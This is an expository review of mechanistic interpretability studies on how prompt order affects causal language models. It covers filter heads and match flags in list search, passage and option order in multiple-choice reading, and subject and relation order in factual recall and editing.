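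- Source prompt: "Cherry, knife, pants, ambulance. Find the fruit. Answer:", which calls for "cherry".
- Target prompt: "Binder, peach, watch, scooter, phone. Find the vehicle. Answer:", which calls for "scooter".

The researchers recorded an attention head's query vector at the last position of the source run and inserted it at the same place in the target run. The head's keys and values still came from the target's list. If the query vector encodes the request for a fruit, the head should attend to "peach", which isn't the answer to either prompt. This intervention is narrower than the one in *Look Before You Leap*, which moved a question into another story by replacing the whole state at the last position.

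Patching one head was usually too weak to change the answer, because other heads still carried the old question. The strongest, in layer 35, raised the logit of the wanted item by about 3.5, and the next strongest by only 1.4. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a set of switches to choose heads that work together. Each head $h$ has a switch $m_h$, which ends up as 0 or 1, and the patched run uses the query vector

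$$q_h = m_h\, q_h^{\text{source}} + (1 - m_h)\, q_h^{\text{target}}$$

The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the switches, to minimise

$$-\,\mathrm{logit}(c^*) \;+\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c \ne c^*} \mathrm{logit}(c) \;+\; \lambda \sum_h m_h$$

where $c^*$ is the item in the target list that fits the source question, and $n$ is the number of items in that list. The first two terms favour "peach" over the other items, and the last keeps the number of heads small. With $\lambda = 0.02$ and 1,024 training examples, 79 heads remained, fewer than 2% of the total and mostly in the middle layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues call them filter heads, after the programming function that picks out the items in a list that meet a condition.

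They then tested these heads on 512 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly without a patch. Replacing all 79 query vectors made the item that fitted the source question the most probable item in the target list in 86.3% of pairs. Patching 79 random heads never had this effect.

Two refinements helped. The query vectors also carried some information about the answer's position in the source list, so the researchers averaged them over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions. This added 7 to 10 percentage points. They also patched the last two positions, "Answer" and the colon, because the model may begin its search at "Answer". Patching only the colon, which could still pick up the result of the target run's own search from "Answer", gave a score of 0.819.

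The query vectors encode the question rather than the answer "cherry". A query that encoded "cherry" could also have led the model to choose "peach", because a peach is more like a cherry than a scooter is. But the score was still 0.80 when no item in the source list fitted its question. The key vectors encode the properties that the query has to match. When the researchers patched the query vectors and then swapped the key vectors of "peach" and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases.

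The model also depends on these heads. When Sen Sharma and colleagues let them attend only to the start of the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%. Doing the same to random heads left accuracy at 99.6%.

### What the items can offer before the question

When the question comes last, filter heads can select items only by properties already available from the items' states. Heads found with questions about objects also worked for people's professions, scoring 0.836, but they scored only 0.504 for nationalities and 0.041 for rhymes.

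Adding the line "Recall the nationality of these people:" before the names raised the nationality score to 0.625. Because the line came first, it could change the model's internal states at the names. A similar line for landmarks raised the score for identifying the landmark in a given country from 0.576 to 0.670.

Filter heads were not important for every question-last task. When the heads chosen for counting the items in a category were disabled, the model still gave 90% of its previously correct answers. It kept 99% on the task of saying whether the list contained any such item. In these tasks too, the causal mask prevents the model from comparing the items with the question until after the list. Other components may make this comparison, perhaps at the question's own positions, since the experiment blocked attention only from the last position.

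### The same patch with the question first

When both prompts put the question first, replacing the filter heads' query vectors had almost no effect. The score fell to near zero in Llama and was 0.055 in a second model, Gemma 2 27B. Gemma's accuracy was again almost the same in both orders, 99.41% with the question first and 99.02% with it last.

The Gemma results also cover pairs in which the source and target have different orders:

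| Order of the source prompt | Target with question last | Target with question first |
|---|---|---|
| Question last | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question first | 0.190 | 0.055 |

The source and target prompts both contribute to the drop. Query vectors from question-first prompts work less well even in a question-last target, so they seem to carry less information about the question. A query vector from a question-last prompt succeeds only half as often in a question-first target as in a question-last one, so something in the question-first target must compete with it.

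The researchers had selected the filter heads using question-last prompts, so different heads may do the same job when the question comes first. This is less of a problem for another of their experiments, which replaced the whole states at the last two positions, one layer at a time, and so changed the input to every head at those positions. In the question-last order, patches between layers 30 and 55 made the item that fitted the source question the top choice in about 70% of cases. In the question-first order, the same patches raised that item's logit, but never above that of the target's own answer. From about layer 60, patching copied the source's finished answer in both orders.

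### A mark on the matching item

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that in the question-first order the model makes the comparison earlier.

1. It processes "Find the fruit".
2. At each item, attention can read the question, and the model checks whether the item fits it.
3. The model stores the result in the item's state. They call this mark a match flag.
4. At the end of the prompt, the model looks for the item with the flag and has no need to compare every item with the question again.

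Programmers call the two approaches eager and lazy evaluation. An eager program computes a result as soon as it has the inputs, and a lazy one waits until the result is needed. A causal transformer can use eager evaluation here only if the question comes before the list.

The proposal would explain why the query patch fails. In a question-first source run, the query at the end may mainly encode "find the flagged item". In the target run, the flag is on the target's own answer, so the patched head still leads to "scooter".

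### Removing the flag

To test this, the researchers recorded each item's states in a neutral text that contained the word but no question. They then used these states to replace those of every item in the list prompt, at every layer. The new state at "peach" still represented a peach, but it could not depend on the request for a fruit.

| Prompt order | Accuracy with neutral item states |
|---|---|
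| Question first | 46.09% |
| Question last | 96.06% |

A neutral text differs from the list prompt before the item, so the replaced states can differ in both orders, and neither loss is guaranteed to be zero. In both orders, neutral states lack the information that the items' states normally carry from the rest of the list, but the 96.06% result shows that the model could do without nearly all of it when the question came last. The much larger loss in the question-first order is therefore probably due to the missing information about the question.

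But 46.09% is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five items. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from filter heads, which can still compare the items with the question at the end. Some may come from flags at positions that the intervention did not change, such as the comma after each item.

### Planting the flag on another item

Removing information can disturb a computation in many ways, so the researchers also tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. An example from Sen Sharma and colleagues' slides uses the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife". Suppose the target prompt asks for the fruit and the source prompt asks for the vehicle, with the same list in both. The intervention has two parts:

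1. At the last two positions, replace the target run's states at a single layer with those from the source run.
2. Replace the states of every item at all layers. The states for "Monkey" come from a prompt that asks for an animal, so they should contain a flag. The states for each other item come from a prompt whose question that item does not fit, such as one asking for furniture, so they should not.

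After this, "Monkey" should be the only item with a flag, although it answers neither the source nor the target question. In the question-first order, the model consistently chose "Monkey" when the first part of the intervention was applied in the lower or middle layers, even though the prompt still began by asking for a fruit and the list still contained "Peach". Without the second part, the model chose "Peach" at these layers, so planting the flag nearly swapped the two items' logits. In high layers, the first part copied the source run's finished answer, "Truck".

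This is the strongest evidence for match flags, because damage to the states would not explain why the model answered "Monkey". But it does not show that the flag is a single yes-or-no signal. The researchers replaced whole states, so the monkey's states could also have contained the information that the question asked for an animal.

The researchers ran the same test with the question last and report that planting the flag made almost no difference. But all the prompts contained the same list. If the opening words and item order also matched, the effect had to be zero, because the second part of the intervention replaced every item state with an identical one.

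The paper calls the results with and without the second part "almost indistinguishable". Any gap beyond rounding would suggest that the prompts already differed before the question. Sen Sharma and colleagues explain that the model could not compute a flag in this order. Their result is a useful check on the code, but it adds no evidence about what the model has learned.

The question-last evidence must therefore come from the neutral-text test. Another informative test would be to patch the monkey's flagged states from a question-first prompt into a question-last one. Those states would differ from the ones they replace, so the experiment could show whether the model follows a flag that would not normally be there.

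### Both mechanisms in one prompt

Filter heads still work when the question comes first. In Llama, query vectors from question-first prompts scored 0.398 when patched into question-last prompts, compared with 0.863 in the main experiment. The target list had no flags, so a query that only matched flags should have failed. The last position of a question-first prompt must therefore still hold a usable, though weaker, version of the question.

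This shows that the information is present, but not how much the model relies on it when flags are also available. The experiment that disabled the filter heads used question-last prompts, so it does not measure that reliance either. The 46.09% accuracy without flags suggests that the model has some way to recover, and filter heads are a plausible one.

Researchers who used only question-last prompts would have found the filter heads and could reasonably have concluded that this is how the model searches a list. If they had used only question-first prompts, they would have found a score near zero for the same heads and might have concluded that the model has no representation of "is this a fruit?" that works on another list. The model is equally accurate in both orders, so its accuracy would not have given them a reason to suspect a second mechanism in either case.

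### Other models and multiple-choice questions

The Gemma 2 27B experiments reproduced the main results, including those of the flag-planting test. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found filter heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with question-last scores of 0.826 and 0.856. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied such heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, a model from another family, in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They compared how queries and keys vary together when an item belongs to the requested category and when it does not. The difference identifies a small set of directions in which the query and key match, and they found such directions for categories in the filter heads. This supports the deferred-evaluation account, though it does not test match flags.

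Multiple-choice questions provide separate evidence of something like a flag. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B a question followed by four lettered options. They trained a linear probe on questions from a school science test to predict, from the state at the line break after each option, whether the model would choose that option. In the middle and higher layers of both models, the same probe identified the right option every time in a simple task about colors.

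Wong and colleagues could also predict the position of the winning option from the state just after the last option, before the prompt asked for an answer. When they reassigned the letters, the probe at this point still found the winning option but no longer its letter. The letter became readable only near the end of the prompt. The models therefore seem to evaluate the options as they read them and look up the letter later. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, though finding it at this location suggests that it might. If list prompts also keep flags on the separators between items, replacing only the items' states would leave those flags in place.

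The blog post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that flags are not the main mechanism. It examines three combinations of Llama 3 model and question type, each with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. For each order, it lists the attention heads that make the largest direct contributions to the correct answer. The two lists are nearly the same, with the top heads in the same sequence. Flags can't work when the question comes last, so the post infers that the models mainly use some other mechanism in both orders.

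That inference is weaker than it looks, because heads could write the answer to the output whether they find the option by its flag or by comparing it with the question. The post acknowledges that its method could not distinguish these cases. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested the difference more directly by changing what the heads look for and what the items contain.

The post also gives an example in which a flag would not work even with the question first: "Which of these hands would win in a game of rock-paper-scissors?" If the first option is "rock", the model cannot yet mark it as right or wrong, because the other hand comes later. The same is true of finding the largest number in a list. The model can track the largest number so far, but it cannot determine the answer until the list ends.

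### Tasks where the question-first order works differently

Putting the question before the text does not always move the decisive information into the text's states. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with versions trained further, and patched states from one version into the other at layer 16. Even with the question first, patching the text's states accounted for only 3% to 22% of the difference between the versions in how well their answers separated two alternatives.

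The paper warns against concluding that the text's states were irrelevant, because by layer 16 later positions had already read the unpatched states in the layers below. With the question last, patching at layer 8 did have an effect in one of the models. Sen Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the items' states at every layer, so later positions could not read an unpatched version of any item.

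In models that process images as well as text, the answer position at the end of the prompt can make too little use of a question placed first, even though the model could have marked the relevant parts of the image that followed. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) examined 150 pairs of prompts in which a model answered correctly when the question followed the image and wrongly when it came first. The answer position's attention to the question peaked at 0.068 with the question first and 0.148 with it last. The model settled early on a wrong answer suggested by the image in 41% of the pairs with the question first, compared with 2% with it last. All 150 pairs are cases in which the question-first order failed, so these figures do not show how often it fails.

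## Answer options placed before or after the passage

The models found the fruit in a list equally well whether the question came first or last, but prompt order can affect reading comprehension. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee gave 21 decoder-only models a passage, a question about it and four possible answers. These models chose the right answer 69.26% of the time when the passage came first and 54.54% when it came last.

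An invented example shows the two orders:

- Passage-first order: "There were no flights, so Mara took the train. How did Mara travel? A: by plane, B: by train, C: by bus, D: by car."
- Passage-last order: "How did Mara travel? A: by plane, B: by train, C: by bus, D: by car. There were no flights, so Mara took the train."

Both versions end with "Among A to D, the answer is:", and the letter with the highest logit counts as the model's answer. Random guessing would therefore give 25% accuracy.

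The models had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families. All of them did worse on average with the passage last. The loss was 24.8 percentage points on RACE-M and 20.8 on RACE-H, two sets of English exams from Chinese schools. It was only 7.3 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 6.2 on LogiQA, a logic test. Ok and Lee suggest that longer passages make the loss worse, since those in RACE are several times longer than the others. But RACE-H has longer passages than RACE-M and a smaller loss. The other two tests also leave less to lose. The models averaged only 39% on LogiQA even in the better order, and many SciQ questions need no passage at all. (Google's Gemini 3 Flash gets 93% of them right without it.)

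The loss also depended on which letter was correct, falling from 22.4 points for A to 9.9 for D. Ok and Lee point out that D is the closest option to the passage, but the mask stops D's tokens from attending to the passage just as it does A's. A tendency to guess D when unsure would produce the same pattern.

### Earlier evidence that order matters

Putting the passage first was already known to help with questions that have no answer options. *It Is Not About What You Say* (Shaier, Hunter and Wense, 2024) found that this order raised average accuracy from 36.44% to 49.90%. GPT-J's accuracy on one test rose from 33.3% to 64.5%, though two results on another test fell slightly. The order can also affect how much a model relies on the passage. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) reports that, in preliminary tests with incorrect passages, GPT-4o-mini relied more on knowledge from training when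 the question came first and was more easily misled when the passage came first.

The order of facts within a problem also affects accuracy. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave models puzzles with if-then rules and asked for a proof. On puzzles that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo succeeded 96.5% of the time when the rules appeared in the order of the proof, and between 76.0% and 84.5% in other orders. PaLM 2-L's success rate fell from 88.0% to 57.5% when the rules appeared in reverse order. Reordering the sentences in school maths problems reduced GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 94.1% to 85.0%, but this drop is probably larger than usual because the researchers searched for orders that made a model fail.

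Chen and colleagues did not determine the cause, but they suggested autoregressive design and training data as candidates. The causal mask can be only part of the explanation, because the models read all the rules before writing their proofs.

A model can be accurate even if it represents different orders differently. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, shuffled rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked 16 models for results such as G(F(3)). The more accurate models had internal states that distinguished the orders more clearly. The three rank correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.86, but the weakest was no longer significant after controlling for model size.

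### Unfamiliar format and forgotten options

Before turning to the mask, Ok and Lee considered other explanations for the lower accuracy, including that models see the passage-last order less often in training. If instruction training were responsible, instruction-trained models should show a larger gap than their base versions. Across nine matched pairs, the average gap was 14.12 points with instruction training and 14.70 without it. Adding five worked examples in the passage-last order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

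These results make it unlikely that an unfamiliar format is the whole explanation, but they do not rule out training as a cause. Both versions of a model share the same pretraining, and five examples are a weak substitute for further training. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks* (2024) reports on a version of Llama 2 further trained on exam questions like those in RACE. On those questions, the estimated information that the passage gave about the model's answer was 0.133 in both orders. This suggests that a trained model can use a passage equally well in either place. However, it is unclear where the options stood in the reversed prompt, and if they came after the passage, their tokens could still attend to it. A better test would train two copies of the same model, one on each order.

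The other explanation was that the models forget the options while reading the passage. Ok and Lee asked the models to repeat each option word for word after the prompt. The models succeeded 94.7% of the time when the passage came last and 93.5% when it came first, so forgetting cannot explain the loss.

### Which architectures lose accuracy

If the mask causes the gap, the gap should be smaller in models where the option tokens can attend to a later passage. Ok and Lee tested several such models and some that process text strictly from left to right.

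| Models | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 decoder-only transformers | 69.3% | 54.5% | 14.72 |
| Flan-T5, encoder-decoder (4 sizes) | 68.0% | 65.7% | 2.30 |
| BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, encoders (6 models) | 21.7% | 21.7% | −0.02 |
| Dream 7B, diffusion, base | 77.6% | 78.0% | −0.43 |
| Dream 7B, diffusion, instruction-trained | 79.6% | 78.1% | 1.50 |
| FalconMamba 7B, state-space (2 versions) | 73.1% | 54.6% | 18.5 |

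The gap of 0.02 points for the encoders cannot serve as a control, because all six models scored between 20.9% and 23.8%, slightly below chance, and so had no above-chance accuracy to lose. Ok and Lee set aside five small Mamba models for the same reason.

Flan-T5 is a much better comparison because it matches the decoder-only models in the passage-first order. Its encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions, and the gap between the two orders is only 2.30 points. Dream is better still because it started from the weights of Qwen2.5. An ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size loses 16.4 points when the passage comes last, while Dream loses almost none. Dream's further training changed more than the mask, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the mask's effect, but such a large difference is hard to explain without the change of mask.

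FalconMamba has no attention and therefore no attention mask, but it carries a running summary from left to right, so its states also cannot depend on later tokens. Its gap of 18.5 points suggests that one-way processing in general causes the problem. Qwen3-Next, a larger model that mixes attention with a similar running summary, lost 20.1 points on LogiQA, the only test Ok and Lee report for it.

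### Blocking, copying and repeating

Ok and Lee also changed which tokens the options could attend to within a single model. They first put the passage before the options and set the mask term $m_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ wherever position $i$ was in the options and position $j$ was in the passage. Average accuracy fell from 69.26% to 42.46%.

That is 12 points *below* the passage-last order, although the block should be the milder restriction. With the passage first, the question's states can contain information from the passage, and the options can still read the question. The extra damage must therefore have another source. Averaging the per-model results by family shows where it occurred:

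| Change in accuracy (points) | Llama (6 models) | Qwen (11 models) | Gemma (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the passage from first to last | −13 | −16 | −14 |
| Passage first, options blocked from reading it | −13 | −40 | −11 |
| Passage last, option states copied in | −1 | +9 | +7 |
| Passage last, options repeated at the end | +8 | +7 | +11 |

Most of the Qwen models fell to about chance. Qwen2.5 3B dropped from 97.8% to 24.5% on SciQ, but it scores about 93% there with the passage last, when the options also have no access to it. The block evidently disrupted something else in these models. The Llama and Gemma results are more informative, because the block cost them about as much as the change of order did. (The paper's main text gives drops of 25 to 28 points for all three families, which does not match its per-model results.)

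In the second intervention, Ok and Lee patched activations between the two orders. For each question, they ran the passage-first prompt as the source and the passage-last prompt as the target. They matched the option tokens in the two runs and copied their states from the source into the target at the middle and upper layers, for example layers 12 to 23 in a model with 24. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points to 60.49%, recovering about two fifths of the gap.

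The gain was uneven across the 21 models. Accuracy rose by 16.6 points in Qwen3 4B but fell in six models, including four of the six Llama models. In Llama, the options' access to the passage seems to matter, yet copying their states does not help, possibly because the useful information is next to the options instead of in them. In the multiple-choice experiments described earlier, Wong and colleagues could read the model's choice from the line break after each option, and a patch limited to the words of the options might miss information stored there.

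In the third intervention, Ok and Lee changed only the prompt, repeating the options after the passage so that the second copy could attend to everything before it. Accuracy rose by 8.2 points to 62.76%, and all 21 models improved on average. This is the most convincing of the three interventions because it neither blocks attention nor inserts states from another run. Repetition could still help for reasons unrelated to the mask, and repeating the options in the passage-first order as well would help measure that effect. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that repeating the whole prompt helped more when the options came before the question than after it.

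### What the copied states prove

Write $C$ for the passage (the context), $Q$ for the question and $O$ for the options. The option states then have the form

$$h_O^{\text{first}} = f(C, Q, O), \qquad h_O^{\text{last}} = f(Q, O)$$

where the labels say where the passage stands. In the passage-first run, the state at "by train" can encode that the passage supports this option. In the passage-last run, it can't.

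So the target run could not have produced the states that Ok and Lee copied into it. In the source run, information moved from the passage to the options. Ok and Lee then copied the resulting states into the option positions of the target run, and from there the information moved forward to the answer position. The improvement shows that a model can use such states when the passage comes last. It is not evidence that information flowed back from the passage to the options, and Ok and Lee do not claim that it is.

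The usual guarantee that patching has zero effect does not apply here, because the two prompts already differ before the options. Patching also copies the states to different positions.

The copied states may describe the options in a way that makes them easier to compare with the passage, or they may already contain the answer, B. Either would raise accuracy, because both runs use the same passage and have the same correct answer, so the result doesn't show which is true. An experimenter could test this by keeping the question and options but using a source passage in which Mara flies. If the patched model then switches to "by plane", the states contain an answer from the source passage. If they only describe the options more usefully, the model should still follow the target's passage and answer "by train".

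### Whether the model can use a passage that comes last

Ok and Lee conclude that the mask makes a passage in last place "effectively inaccessible". This is true for the options, but the answer position comes after everything else and can attend to the passage directly. The passage positions can also attend to the question and the options, so the state at "train" in the passage could record that it matches option B. This would be like the match flags in the list tasks, except that the flag would be stored at the evidence.

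Some results suggest that the models make little use of a late passage. On average, they did about as well without any passage as with the passage last. Ok and Lee also estimated how much each token contributed to the answer by multiplying its embedding by the gradient. The passage's share fell from 0.797 when it came first to 0.335 when it came last, which is still a substantial contribution.

Other results show that a late passage can help a great deal, though less than an early one. Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.4% with no passage, 75.5% with the passage last and 87.4% with it first. Ok and Lee also tested ten smaller models on SQuAD 2.0, where the model has to write its own answer. The score, based on word overlap with the correct answer, was 17.3 without the passage, 49.5 with the passage after the question and 61.2 with it before.

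The SQuAD result also shows that the options' lack of access to the passage cannot be the whole explanation, because the task had no options. Ok and Lee argue that the question has the same limitation, since its tokens cannot attend to the passage when it comes first. In that order, the passage tokens can attend to the question, which would have let the models use the question to assess each passage when Ok and Lee added four irrelevant passages to the relevant one. The models still scored only 24.7, compared with 39.9 when the question came last.

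The mask determines which part of a prompt can attend to the other, so the two orders can give different results. Which order works better depends on what the model has learned to do at each position, so training may still be part of the cause even if one-way processing is necessary for most of the gap. The study did not test prompts with the question first, then the passage, then the options. This order would let the passage attend to the question and the options attend to both, and would show how much of the loss comes from the options alone.

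### Reasoning before answering

The model can also compare the options with a passage that follows them by writing out its reasoning, since the new tokens can draw on the whole prompt. In the open models, step-by-step reasoning reduced the accuracy gap between the two orders from 14.72 to 7.47 points. That could reflect higher accuracy in one order or lower accuracy in the other, so the smaller gap alone does not show how much reasoning helped when the passage came last.

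The result for Gemini 3 Flash is clearer. Ok and Lee turned off its built-in reasoning and compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning. With written reasoning, the gap between the two orders fell from 11.84 to 1.97 points. Accuracy rose from 87.4% to 92.9% with the passage first and from 75.5% to 90.9% with it last. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 6.5 points when there was no passage, so most of the 15.4-point gain in the passage-last order probably came from better use of the passage. This fits the view that a late passage is available to the model but hard to use in a single step.

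### Why order costs nothing in the list tasks

Ok and Lee's study shares two models with the list experiments of Sen Sharma and colleagues, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model | List, question first | List, question last | Reading, passage first | Reading, passage last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 99.5% | 98.4% | 77.0% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 98.9% | 99.6% | 81.7% | 69.0% |

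When the question follows a list, the items' states contain no information about the question, just as the options' states contain none about a passage that comes after them. The models still find the fruit almost every time, so they can make the comparison afterward without losing accuracy, at least when the comparison is simple.

The difference is probably in what the comparison requires. The state at "peach" can already represent that a peach is a fruit, so an attention head that selects fruits can match on that. But whether "by train" is the right answer depends on the passage, and exam questions often require the model to combine several sentences or infer something the passage never states. The model can do some of this work at each option, over many layers, if the options come after the passage. Otherwise it has to do the work at the passage or at the end of the prompt.

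The list task may also be too easy to show whether one order lowers accuracy. Accuracy is near 100% in both orders, which even a weaker method of comparison might achieve. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested harder list tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 50.9% at finding the first item of a given kind and 63.3% at counting items. They report those scores only with the question last, so the effect of order on these harder tasks is unknown.

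## Subject and relation order in factual recall

In the experiments so far, the facts were in the prompt. A model can also answer from facts it learned in training, for example by completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The *subject* of this prompt is the Space Needle, and the *relation*, which corresponds to the question in the earlier experiments, is its location. The relation can also come first, as in "The location of the Space Needle is". The model can combine the two parts at the subject only if the relation comes first; otherwise it has to combine them at a later token.

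### Causal tracing and the early site

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the states that matter most when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is the restoring experiment described earlier, with noise on the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The program puts back the clean state at one position and layer at a time, and the score of a state is the probability it brings back:

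$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

where $o$ is the right answer. The noise can do severe damage. In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), it reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. For the Space Needle, this token is "le", the end of "Needle". Meng and colleagues call this region the early site. They also found an unsurprising late site at the last position in the top layers.

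At the early site, restoring the outputs of feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues also restored a clean state while holding the feed-forward blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. The low-layer states evidently matter because the middle feed-forward blocks process them. Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the last position. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gathering of subject information at this token as part of the standard account.

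### What the subject state can contain

When a prompt begins with "The Space Needle", the state at the subject's last token, "le", is the same whether the text continues with "is in downtown" or "was designed by". Patching that state from one prompt into the other therefore cannot have any effect. The state can contain information about Seattle, but it cannot mark Seattle as the answer, because nothing up to that point indicates that the answer will be a location.

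One solution is for the model to retrieve many facts about the subject at once. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) converts the state at the last subject token into a ranking of the vocabulary and examines the top 50 tokens. In the middle and upper layers, close to half of these tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Tony". The paper concludes that the model first adds many attributes to the subject state, then moves information about the relation to the last position, and finally uses attention there to extract the attribute that fits.

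Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found attention heads in Pythia-2.8b that extract the same attribute of a subject whatever the relation. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raised the logit of "basketball". Other heads and the feed-forward blocks raised the logits of many countries, and the right answer ranked highest because it received contributions from both the subject and the relation. Such unselective extraction makes sense if the subject state has to serve every possible relation.

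Even when a sentence puts the subject first, earlier text can indicate the relation. If a prompt lists the capitals of three other countries and then gives "France", the hidden state at "France" can already depend on that pattern.

### What changes when the relation comes first

Write $s$ for the subject's tokens and $r$ for the relation's. In the two orders, the states at the end of each part have the form

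$$\text{subject first:}\quad h_s = f(s), \quad h_r = g(s, r)$$

$$\text{relation first:}\quad h_r = f'(r), \quad h_s = g'(r, s)$$

In "The location of the Space Needle is", the relation comes before the subject, so the state at "le" can combine the subject with the request for a location. That state could represent Seattle but not the architect. The model may still retrieve the same broad set of facts as it does when the subject comes first, so an experiment has to determine which happens.

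Prompt order also determines which states the noise can reach. In the relation-first prompt, "The location of" comes before the noise, so its states are unchanged and restoring them cannot have an effect. In the subject-first prompt, the relation comes after the noise, which may have changed its states, so restoring them can help recover the original answer.

The reverse holds if an experimenter adds noise to the relation instead. The table shows what can happen when the experimenter restores states in the part without noise.

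| Prompt order | Noise on the subject, relation states restored | Noise on the relation, subject states restored |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, then relation | Effect possible | Guaranteed zero |
| Relation, then subject | Guaranteed zero | Effect possible |

If the subject is "the Space Needle", the relation-first prompt has eight tokens and the noise starts at the fourth, so the first three columns of its heat map must be zero at every layer. The subject-first prompt has no such columns because the noise starts at its first token.

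Heat maps from the two orders therefore cannot be compared cell by cell. If the relation column has a clear effect in one map and none in the other, this does not show that the model relies less on the relation in the second case, because the relation's states were never damaged there. If both maps have a peak at the last subject token, the state there may hold a range of attributes in one order and a selected answer in the other. An average over prompts of both orders mixes measured effects with guaranteed zeros.

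### Adding noise to the relation

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced facts by adding noise to the relation. They separated the relation words that come before the subject from those that come after it. In "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", for example, "The mother tongue language of" comes before the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring activations at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points on average across layers, compared with 0.03 points at the relation words before the subject and 0.04 at the subject's last token. Llama 2 showed a similar but very faint pattern, with 0.06 points at the last relation token and 0.01 at the words before the subject.

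Liu and colleagues conclude that the last relation token is what matters for the relation. The low scores at other positions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. When a prompt begins with the subject, noise on the relation cannot reach the subject's states, so those prompts can only add zeros to the subject's average. The last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, where a restored activation can affect the answer directly. An activation restored before the subject can affect it only through later positions, while other relation words remain noisy. A relation placed before the subject could therefore affect the subject's states and still score close to zero in this test.

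Liu and colleagues make a stronger argument about editing. Meng and colleagues used the early site to change facts in a model. Their method, ROME, alters the weights of one feed-forward block so that the activity typical of a subject's last token produces a new output. Liu and colleagues point out that this can change more than the intended fact. After an edit that makes the footballer Marco Reus a citizen of Britain, the model may also give British answers about his wife. The edit acts at the subject, where a causal model cannot yet use a relation that comes later in the prompt.

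Putting the relation first would not necessarily fix this. ROME identifies a subject by averaging the activity at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts placed before it. This averaging is meant to make the edit work in any context, but it also removes most of what a particular preceding relation might add.

Liu and colleagues instead edit at the last relation token, in the middle-to-upper layers, where the state can depend on both the subject and the relation. That edit alone also changed the same relation for other subjects, so they added a constraint to distinguish between subjects. Their method beat earlier ones by over 30% on a test of whether the subject's other facts stay unchanged.

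### Comparisons between the two orders

Geva and colleagues compared the orders using attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions. They stopped the last position from attending to either the subject or all the other earlier tokens, which they counted as the relation. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, blocking the subject reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking the relation reduced it by 35% to 45%. Blocking the relation had its effect at lower layers than blocking the subject.

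They then separated the prompts that begin with the subject from the rest. The subject's information reached the last position at about the same layers in both groups. Blocking the relation did more damage when it came first, and the damage was spread across all the layers.

Geva and colleagues attribute this difference to the first position. GPT-like models lose accuracy when the last position cannot attend to the first token, whatever that token is, and in relation-first prompts it is part of the relation. When they repeated the main experiment without blocking the first position, the largest loss from blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the loss from blocking the relation fell from about 20% to less than 5%. These drops support their explanation, but the repeat pooled both orders, so it does not show whether the difference between the orders disappeared.

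Their split is also rough, since it would count "In France, the capital is" as relation-first even though "In" hardly indicates the relation. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout with a narrower definition of the relation's tokens and found that both parts sent information to the last position in layers 10 to 20.

The knockout blocks only direct attention from the last position. When the relation comes first, its information can also travel through the subject state, which the knockout leaves open. If a model relied heavily on this path, the knockout would underestimate the relation's importance.

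In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) avoided the problem of guaranteed zeros by comparing only the last position, which comes after both the subject and the relation in either order. Their main template puts the subject first, as in "Given banana, the color of this fruit is". In Mistral 7B, they added noise to the subject or the relation, then restored states at the last position. Restoring the first few layers had no effect. Restoring layers 4 to 15 helped only when the noise was on the relation, and restoring layers 16 to 31 helped in both cases.

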